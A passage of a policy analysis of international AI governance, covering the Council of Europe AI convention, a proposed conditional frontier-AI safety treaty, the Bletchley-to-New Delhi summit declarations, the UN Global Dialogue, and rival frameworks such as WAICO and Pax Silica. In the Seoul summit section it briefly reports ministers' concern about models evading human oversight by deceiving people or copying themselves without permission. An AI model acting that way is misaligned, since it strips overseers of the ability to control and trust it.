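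The convention also has few mechanisms for becoming stricter. Parties must report on what they have done within two years of joining and set up independent oversight at home, but they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so any one party can block it. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a majority could tighten the cuts for everyone. A party to the AI convention can also leave after little more than three months' notice.

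Of the 21 signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database, only the EU has ratified the convention. It still needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. To be in force by early December 2026, it would have needed the last of these by the end of August. No EU country has signed in its own name, so the three would have to come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino would also be enough, because the convention, unlike the Montreal Protocol, does not require the ratifying states to account for most of the problem.

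Neither of the critical states, the United States and China, is bound by the convention. The United States signed it in September 2024 but has not ratified it. China has not signed, and can join only once the convention is in force and all the parties have agreed to invite it. The convention therefore fails the first condition for strong consensus. Ratification by both states would not be enough, because each government could still exempt its security work and choose mild measures for its companies. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, but nothing obliges the parties to negotiate any.

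### A proposal for a binding AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would go much further on frontier AI. They call it conditional because it would let companies continue developing advanced models unless a safety assessment found an unacceptable risk. It would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and they think it can only work if the United States and China join.

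The treaty's rules would apply to developers that train a model using more than a set amount of computation, usually counted in floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps). Scholefield and colleagues do not name a threshold, and the proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. They would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the threshold. The institutes could also revise it or add other criteria.

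Suppose a company planned a training run above the threshold. Its cloud provider would have to identify the company and report how much computing power it used. During training, a safety institute or another public body would test the model at set intervals, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Other auditors, possibly private, would check the company's security against theft, its plans for handling risk and its safety culture. If the institutes were not convinced that the risk was acceptable, the company's government would have to make the company pause. Governments would check on each other mainly by tracking chips and data centres, and perhaps through inspections by an international body.

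This would be a deep agreement, but not necessarily a precise one. Although the threshold is a number, whether a model poses an "unacceptable risk" is a matter of judgement, and two governments could easily disagree about the same model.

The limits of testing make this problem worse. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be of little use to an amateur. Britain's safety institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Some treaty advocates would make developers prove that a model is safe, as in other high-risk industries. But they accept that developers cannot yet fully explain how their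 systems reach conclusions, so a strict version of that rule could stop nearly all frontier development.

Critics of the threshold point out that more computation tends to make models more capable, but that this observed pattern may not always hold. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the dangerous models. Some researchers would therefore revise it every couple of months. That would be hard if each change needed approval from national parliaments, so the plan to let technical bodies set the threshold is one of the proposal's better features.

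Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. Its summary gives an international network of safety institutes the authority to pause development, but its detailed provisions leave each state responsible for enforcing a pause. If Washington decided an American model was safe enough and Beijing disagreed, Beijing would have no clear remedy. Each institute might also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. This would reduce China's objection to giving foreigners access to model weights, but would require each government to trust the other's tests.

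The treaty's main provisions also contain no penalty for staying out, though Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and the sharing of benefits as the most promising incentives. They cite research finding that treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and include means of enforcement. One proposal they review, which is close to Montreal's design, would certify countries that meet common standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Using this approach before both critical states had joined would be risky, however, because a trade ban by either one against the other could just add to their rivalry.

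Some researchers think any such treaty is unachievable for now because governments are competing and ratification is slow. They would rather strengthen existing institutions and voluntary rules. Scholefield and colleagues themselves expect that public opinion may have to change first, perhaps only after AI has done visible harm. Much of the preparation they recommend, such as incident reporting and security audits, could begin without a treaty.

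### Whether a narrower agreement is easier

The argument for a broad treaty is that governments can trade concessions across subjects, and that separate treaties for each danger could fragment the rules. A framework convention that lists its planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, could provide some of the benefits of both broad and narrow treaties. The ozone negotiations combined a vague framework with strict limits on a short list of chemicals.

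A narrow subject is easier to negotiate when the parties can count what they are limiting, as with CFCs and missiles. But narrowness does not guarantee depth or compliance. The ban on biological weapons was narrow, yet the Soviet Union violated it on a vast scale. If the United States and China turned their matching statements on human control of nuclear weapons into a treaty, it would be narrow and binding but require almost nothing new of either. The conditional AI safety treaty, by contrast, might require a lot of only a few companies, because it would apply to their most valuable work.

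Strong consensus probably has the best prospects on dangers that both governments want to avoid and neither sees as a source of advantage. A rule against releasing models that can help amateurs make biological weapons might qualify. It would have some depth, because companies would need to test their models before release and sometimes hold them back. Righetti has suggested a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make such a weapon, which could give negotiators a clearer trigger than computation alone. Each government could test the other country's released models without inspecting any laboratory. The rule would not cover models that companies or armies kept for their own use, where competition between the two countries is likely to be hardest to restrain.

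## Weak voluntary consensus

The AI agreements with the widest support tend to require the least of the governments that accept them. Political scientists noticed the same tendency in other fields long before the first AI summit, and one of them, Arild Underdal, stated it as a general rule, the "law of the least ambitious program".

### Underdal's law

The law of the least ambitious program holds that, when every party has to agree, the least enthusiastic one limits what they can all do together. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) compares this law with two other theories of decision-making in international organisations, both of which predict a strong bias towards the status quo.

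Suppose five states are negotiating limits on AI. Each would accept any text up to a certain depth, and their maximums are 8, 7, 6, 4 and 1. A text that all five accept can have a depth of at most 1. If the other four go ahead without the last state they can agree on a depth of 4, but the last state then promises nothing. Leaving out more states allows deeper texts with fewer participants:

| States taking part | Deepest text they all accept | Depth × number of states |
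|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

The right-hand column is a crude measure of what each text achieves. A group of three scores highest, but only because every state has equal weight. If the least willing state did 75 per cent of the world's frontier AI development, a text of depth 4 without it would cover a quarter of the activity and score no higher than a text of depth 1 that covered everything. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Leaving out China would therefore lower the score less than leaving out the United States, but the score does not account for competition. American negotiators would probably accept less if their main rival stayed outside.

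Hovi and Sprinz point out that the law applies only under particular conditions. Some international bodies decide by majority vote, so the least willing state can be outvoted. Underdal also assumed that each state would act on its own if the talks failed, but in practice an older agreement often stays in place. The most a state will accept can also change. Developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol, for example, because it offered them money and extra time to comply.

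No government has a veto at the AI summits, but a host that wants both the United States and China to endorse the statement still needs wording that both will accept.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Support for the main texts of the four leaders' summits grew overall, while their promises on safety became more specific at Seoul and then faded:

| Summit | Who accepted the text | United States | China | Main promise on safety |
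|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Identify and study frontier risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Keep addressing risks to the integrity of information |
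| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | None beyond recognising that security is important |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their promises were much vaguer. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop domestic safety policies that could differ with national circumstances. A government could do all of this without stopping any company from building or releasing a model.

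A smaller group went further on the second day, when leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from ten AI companies. *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023) records the outcome. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They also planned to invest in their own testing and to share results, where they safely could, with countries where a model would be in use. China was not in the group. It looks like the meeting gave up broader participation for deeper commitments, but China may never have had the choice to join. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Britain had invited China only to the ministerial meeting.

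At Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU issued a leaders' declaration, and a larger group of ministers agreed on a more detailed statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains both. The ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state groups to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

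China took part in the Seoul talks but is not among the signatories listed in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which gives no reason. The Seoul text's greater precision may have deterred China. That would fit its record at the military AI summits, where it endorsed the first text but not the more practical second one. But Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley and not at Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed only at Seoul, so a missing signature does not always mean that a government objected to the text.

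According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain had capped attendance at its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, whereas France brought more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to the next one and focused it on investment, culture, the environment and access to AI. These changes made consensus much harder to reach, although they helped France attract money for its AI industry.

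The Paris statement contains no thresholds for severe risk. Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits and set out plans such as a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 60 signatories, while CSIS counted 61.

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government wanted the text to include more practical clarity on global governance and more about the threat AI poses to national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. But in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint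 what the government disagreed with.

American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. GZERO Media (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance, whose administration had taken office three weeks earlier, told the summit he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety.

Underdal's law explains only part of what happened in Paris. It assumes that states reject texts that go too far, so it cannot account for the British government's objection that the text did not go far enough. Cutting the safety promises also did not persuade the United States to sign, because it objected to other parts of the text.

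India then got both critical states to join the New Delhi declaration, along with Russia, Iran and every member of the G7. Published totals differ because governments kept joining. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, for a total of 89. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) names Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as late additions. The embassy's list already includes Bangladesh, so adding the other two brings the total to 91. The United States is on the embassy's list, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also reported that the US had signed.

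The declaration's wording helps explain why so many governments could agree. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, while "risk" and "safety" do not occur. In the passage closest to AI safety, governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry measures and policies that enable innovation. Elsewhere they mostly "take note" of platforms, playbooks and guidelines. Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, 26 are on the embassy's list. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates had discussed risks such as loss of control with greater urgency than ever, but only in the corridors.

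Leaders did not weaken the text in New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from 10 February, nine days before the declaration's date, that is almost identical to the final version. Officials may have removed stronger language before then, or India may never have proposed any.

The United States still opposed global rules. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported that White House official Michael Kratsios said during the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration may accept cooperation as long as it stays voluntary. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, argues that the United States rejected the Paris statement because it could lead to supranational constraints.

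The content of the two texts probably mattered more than their legal form, since the Paris statement was also non-binding. The Paris signatories supported the planned UN bodies on AI and mentioned gender equality, while the New Delhi declaration mentions neither and stresses respect for national sovereignty. The United States also had other business with India, which joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit.

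Endorsing the New Delhi text required very little of China. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and Perrigo found China almost entirely absent. Both critical states accepted the text, so it is a clearer case of weak voluntary consensus than the Seoul or Paris texts. It is also the shallowest of the four on safety.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, placed even less obligation on governments than a summit declaration does. A declaration comes with a list of the governments that accepted it, but governments do not negotiate a text at the Dialogue, so they had none to accept. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their own summary afterwards.

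Far more countries attended the UN Global Dialogue than were at the signing of any summit declaration. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports over 100. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

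The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first two were that AI could help development if countries weighed its opportunities against its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determined who could benefit. The other two were that governments should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system, and that no single government, company or institution could govern AI alone. Few delegations would disagree with any of these points, but none of them specifies which AI systems a government should restrict.

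The co-chairs did not need anyone's consent to publish the summary, so no state could block it and nobody can hold a government to it. Strictly speaking, the Dialogue did not produce even a weak consensus, because no state accepted a common text.

*The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that governments in Geneva agreed that AI needs governance but not on what that governance is for. Military uses, mass surveillance and the power of large companies received little attention, perhaps because they were most likely to split the meeting. Komaitis still considers it a milestone that so many rival governments met at all. In a policy forum run by Brookings, more than one participant saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's mandate covers only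 one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Whether governments kept their promises

Governments have a fairly good record of keeping promises to build or study something. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and by the Seoul summit Japan and Singapore had created their own, according to the UK Government. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU said they aimed to form an international network around this work. The American and British institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, but the American one was still convening the network in March 2026. The scientific report that began at Bletchley came out before the Paris summit and again before the New Delhi summit.

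Testing has continued too. Brookings notes that the American institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate models before release. A month later President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. The scheme resembles what the smaller group at Bletchley had in mind, but the order states that it creates no compulsory licensing, and it doesn't require officials to use the access to test a model's safety.

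The more demanding promise lapsed, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains the thresholds for severe risk that ministers hoped to prepare after Seoul. The ministers had committed themselves only to an "ambition", so officials may have written proposals that went no further. Companies did better on a related pledge, since many of those that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so by the Paris summit.

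One would expect this difference if governments mainly keep promises that demand little of them. A safety institute gives a government expertise, and the government can ignore the institute's findings. An agreed threshold would let other countries complain when a company in that government's country exceeded it.

It is also unclear how much the declarations caused. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the summit, so the Bletchley text partly recorded decisions they had already made. It may have had more influence on the countries that created institutes later, but they could have been copying the British and American institutes or responding to the same advances in AI.

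### Whether soft law leads to binding rules

Soft law's clearest advantage is speed. The Seoul ministers went well beyond the Bletchley text in under seven months. By contrast, the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in the same month as the Seoul summit, and two years later only the EU had ratified it. Governments can also easily join a declaration late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley text in October 2024, but they can leave just as easily. The United States joined the Seoul texts and refused the Paris statement less than nine months later, without having to withdraw from anything.

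Soft law has also brought in more countries, which has influenced what they discuss. Developing countries had good reason to ask for computing power and training, and the New Delhi declaration is largely about these. Komaitis would judge inclusion by who shapes the agenda, and by that standard New Delhi did better than Bletchley. But safety suffered somewhat, because governments tend to put capacity-building first.

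The stronger claim is that soft law helps bring about binding rules. A speaker at a meeting of the Global Network Initiative in Geneva argued that norms, standards and gatherings like the Dialogue can provide direction while regulation follows. In New Delhi, AI companies had made two modest pledges, on sharing usage data and on testing models in more languages. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan there that any commitments at all were a good sign and might begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

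Some soft law on AI has developed. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and the General Assembly created both within a year. The G7's Hiroshima principles and code of conduct of 2023 led to a reporting framework through which companies disclose how they manage risks. The OECD introduced the framework at the Paris summit, and an update followed in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their summit texts the following month. These two efforts led to new institutions or a more detailed voluntary scheme, but neither they nor any of the four summit declarations created an international legal duty.

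Critics argue the opposite, that declarations replace action. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was so vague. Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking to end the summits so that governments could focus on existing commitments at the UN and elsewhere. Komaitis warns that new dialogues and declarations could become another way of managing disagreement, while governments and companies settle the contentious issues in private.

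To prove this charge, critics would need to find governments that were ready to accept binding rules but settled for a declaration. The current US administration is not an example, since it rejects such rules outright. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, that nothing forces a global conversation. If that is right, binding rules would have been unlikely with or without the summits.

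The summits are weak at following up on promises because they have no permanent staff and each host writes a new agenda. The Seoul ministers set a deadline for their work on thresholds but gave no one the job of reporting on it, and France, the next host, was free to hold a summit about something else.

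## Fragmented and competing frameworks

The leaders' summits on AI form a single series, but much of the rest of AI governance consists of separate frameworks that governments run in parallel. The United States and China have each founded one since December 2025. How much this fragmentation matters for safety depends on whether the frameworks conflict and which dangers they address.

### Degrees of fragmentation

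Nearly every field of international politics has more than one institution and is therefore fragmented to some degree. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg, van Asselt and colleagues, 2009) assesses how badly a field is fragmented by looking at whether a core institution ties the others together, whether the basic norms conflict, and whether the important states support the same institutions.

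Biermann and colleagues call fragmentation synergistic when nearly all the important states belong to one core institution and the other arrangements fit closely around it. Under the ozone treaties, for example, governments ratified different sets of amendments, but all under the same convention. In cooperative fragmentation, the links are looser and some important states stay out of part of the system. In the 2000s, for example, the United States belonged to the UN climate convention but not to the Kyoto Protocol. Fragmentation is conflictive when rival groups of states support institutions with incompatible norms. The biodiversity convention, for instance, gives countries rights over the genetic resources of their plants, while world trade rules protect the patents of companies that use those resources. Biermann and colleagues think the conflictive form generally does more harm than good.

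Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe a scale that runs from a single institution with authority over a whole subject to scattered bodies with hardly any connection. A regime complex, which lies in between, is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single authority above them. Keohane and Victor argue that such complexes arise because states have different interests and are unsure what a large commitment would cost them. They also think a complex can have advantages over one comprehensive treaty, such as being easier for states to adapt, but only if its parts are reasonably coherent.

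A simple test of whether two frameworks are rivals or overlap harmlessly is whether a state or company can comply with both at once. If it can, it faces at most extra paperwork or the stricter of two standards, but if obeying one framework means breaching the other, it has to choose. The test is limited because vague texts nearly always pass, since nobody can say what would breach them, and because overlap that passes can still be burdensome. Some participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe said that reconciling different requirements burdens small organisations and public bodies most.

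### The main frameworks of 2026

| Framework | Members | Purpose | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members by November 2026, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Access to AI, training, common technical standards | Treaty that creates an organisation |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Japan, India and the EU | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure | Non-binding declaration |
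| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Nine or ten governments from the Pax Silica initiative | Protection of sensitive AI technology and infrastructure | Declaration with working groups |
| Hiroshima Process | The G7, including the EU | Conduct and disclosure by developers of advanced AI | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states, with effects on foreign companies | Regulation of AI systems and general-purpose models | Binding law with fines |

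China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, though it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 9 November Xinhua reported that 38 countries had signed and that China had been the first to ratify.

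No major Western democracy was among WAICO's founders. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ten of the original 29 members were African, and three of the eight countries that signed later are also African. Speakers at a Brookings forum a week after the signing therefore seem to have been mistaken when they said that WAICO had few African members.

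WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a post-Soviet communications body. The work on standards could eventually make WAICO a serious rival to Western standard-setters, but so far China has mostly offered practical help. In Shanghai, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years. The Chinese Consulate General in Chicago (2026) also lists planned cooperation centres with six groupings: the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the regional organisations of Southeast Asia and Latin America. Speakers at the Brookings forum thought WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments.

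The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to economic alliances that "promote the adoption of trusted technology". Brookings counts 24 signatories, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The lower figure is easier to confirm, because The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 members and Brookings names three more (Chile, El Salvador and Panama), for a total of 24 including the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. A larger group of 35 signed a joint statement in June favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

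Pax Silica has little money for its stated aims. The State Department expected to fund three projects with $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system in Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals from vetted sources. Bean reports complaints that the initiative is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he defends it.

In mid-November, days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, some of the members went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat the security of AI technology and its infrastructure as a shared responsibility, and promised to better protect sensitive technology that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. The South Korean news report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) lists nine signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates,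 the United Kingdom and the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports ten. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign a week later. The declaration provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

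The Hiroshima Process deals more directly with safety, through company reports on risk. The May 2026 update to the reporting framework added sources of data, and its sponsors have encouraged companies to sort incidents into the OECD's existing categories. But at their June summit in Évian, the G7 leaders concentrated on children's online safety, supply chains and AI infrastructure.

The EU's AI Act is a regional law, but it applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine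 developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the other frameworks in the table has a comparable penalty.

The AI Act's influence abroad depends on access to the European market, so a company can avoid the Act by selling only elsewhere. The Act also exempts military and national security uses. Because it is ordinary legislation, the EU can loosen it without asking any government outside the EU. In 2026 the EU postponed by 16 months the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, although new transparency rules still took effect in August.

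### Where the frameworks conflict

The Western frameworks mostly pass the compliance test, partly because the Hiroshima reports are linked to the AI Act. Chinese law differs more from both. Developers in China must pass government safety and content reviews before they release a model (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). But a company that sells in both China and the West can usually release different versions, at some cost.

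A conflict is more likely when one government restricts access to something another wants to see. In June 2026 the United States suddenly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that this caused massive disruption for foreign companies and governments that used them. If a European regulator demanded access to a model that Washington had barred from export, the developer could not comply with both.

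Kazakhstan is the best test of whether a state can belong to both the American and the Chinese groups. It joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. At that point, neither group asked for anything the other clearly forbade. The San Francisco Declaration would make dual membership harder, because a government that regarded China as one of the "hostile actors" could not easily guard its AI technology while helping WAICO spread it. Kazakhstan is not among the nine signatories named in the Korean report, so it may not have had to choose yet.

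Joining WAICO has not determined whose technology a country uses either. Cameroon, a founding member, is piloting a language model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe. In Tanzania, which signed in July, Chinese companies built the national fibre network, but the head of the government's technology commission told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" in AI. He is developing a system that local companies can use with either country's models.

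The Western frameworks are cooperatively fragmented by the criteria of Biermann and colleagues. The division between the American and Chinese groups is closer to the conflictive form, because the critical states support different institutions and disagree about access to technology. China promotes open-source models, while the United States wants its allies to guard sensitive technology. The division is less severe on safety. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has issued rules on what developers may build, so they are not yet competing frameworks on that subject. The closest either has come to such rules may be the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, which backed WAICO and called for stronger safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

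### Why governments build rival bodies

Governments often forum-shop, taking an issue to whichever institution seems most likely to favour them. In the late 1990s, developing countries that thought world trade rules made medicines too expensive pressed their case at the World Health Organization. In July 2026, the United States kept its participation in the UN Global Dialogue at working level, less than two weeks after hosting its own Pax Silica summit. China sent a very large delegation to the UN technology summit that overlapped with the Dialogue. There, Chinese officials and executives promoted open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere at a meeting of a "Group of Friends" that China had formed in 2025.

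Governments can create a new forum if no existing one suits them. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested Multilateralism*, call this competitive regime creation when the new body is meant to challenge an existing one. They call moving an issue to another existing body regime shifting. They expect either when a coalition is dissatisfied with the current institution, cannot get what it wants there and has a credible alternative outside.

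WAICO fits this theory fairly well. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so it cannot change their AI principles from within, and it has enough money and good enough models to attract members of its own. But the theory assumes an established institution to challenge, and no global body regulates AI. China also remains active at the UN. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

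In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society sets out two views of WAICO. The first is that it is a way to set standards and make countries dependent on China before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that it complements the UN, since its plans for training and computing power closely match a fund that Guterres has proposed. Graylin thinks the first view correctly describes China's intentions and the second describes what WAICO does. That seems a fair reading of WAICO's first few months, but its work on technical standards could change that.

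Pax Silica fits the theory less well. The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI altogether, so it was not trying to replace an AI institution it disliked with a better one. It wanted secure supplies and customers for American technology. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default".

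Xi wants to use WAICO to help align global rules and technical standards. The US State Department told Capelouto that China's offers of partnership lead to dependence and "substandard Chinese technical standards". China and the United States could both gain from a common standard, but each would prefer its own. A country that trains its engineers on one side's systems will find it hard to switch later, so both sides have reason to recruit other countries early.

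Common standards are still possible when companies benefit from selling one design in many countries, as carmakers do. China led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving that all the major car-making powers found acceptable. Companies have less to gain from safety limits on frontier AI, because the limits would restrict the product itself.

Once governments have created separate bodies, their members may have little reason to merge them. According to participants in the Brookings forum, many members of Pax Silica want assurances that they will keep access to American models. Members of WAICO can expect training and Chinese technology. Joining either group requires little of a country, and as long as countries can benefit from both, they have no particular need for a single organisation.

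### One central institution or many linked ones

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare a central body with scattered ones. It finds that a central body would have more political influence and would save governments the expense of attending many forums, which matters most to small and poor countries. A well-designed body could also discourage forum shopping and keep policies on different AI problems from contradicting each other.

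Against this, Cihon and colleagues argue that central institutions are often slow to set up and hard to change, and must choose between wide membership and strict rules, as Underdal's law describes. A badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation, because governments might be stuck with it for decades. They think a well-designed central body could be useful if it covered a coherent set of issues. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being and wanted researchers to monitor whether the separate institutions organised themselves into an adequate system.

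Supporters of a distributed system think that many separate frameworks can work. Tanner and colleagues mention an earlier report from their forum that recommended expanding the network of institutions instead of consolidating it. Participants at their 2026 meeting broadly agreed that having many frameworks was not itself a problem, since it reflected how fast AI was developing. Singapore, for example, released free testing tools and matched companies with outside testers without new legislation. A global body might have spent years negotiating the same thing. Also, if one institution stalls, the others can keep working.

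However, a distributed system is not necessarily more democratic. Participants at the same meeting pointed out that small organisations and civil society groups struggle to take part in international standard-setting. European standards may become the norm worldwide even though companies and governments outside the EU find it hard to influence them. A poor country might have more say in a single forum where it has a vote than in a dozen where it cannot afford to send experts.

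Fragmentation has lasted since 2020, as expected. The evidence on self-organisation is mixed. The Hiroshima framework, the OECD's incident categories and the EU's AI Act have become more closely connected, but their sponsors had similar aims from the start. WAICO and Pax Silica have no comparable links, although links between them would be more valuable. Graylin suggests that Western governments could seek observer status at WAICO and take part in its technical work on testing. This would take little effort and would show whether China wants common standards or only its own.

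### Which safety tasks need one system

Several organisations can separately train officials, pay for computing power and fund safety research. Recipient countries may get better offers if donors compete. Some duplication can also help testing, because two institutes with different methods may find different faults in the same model.

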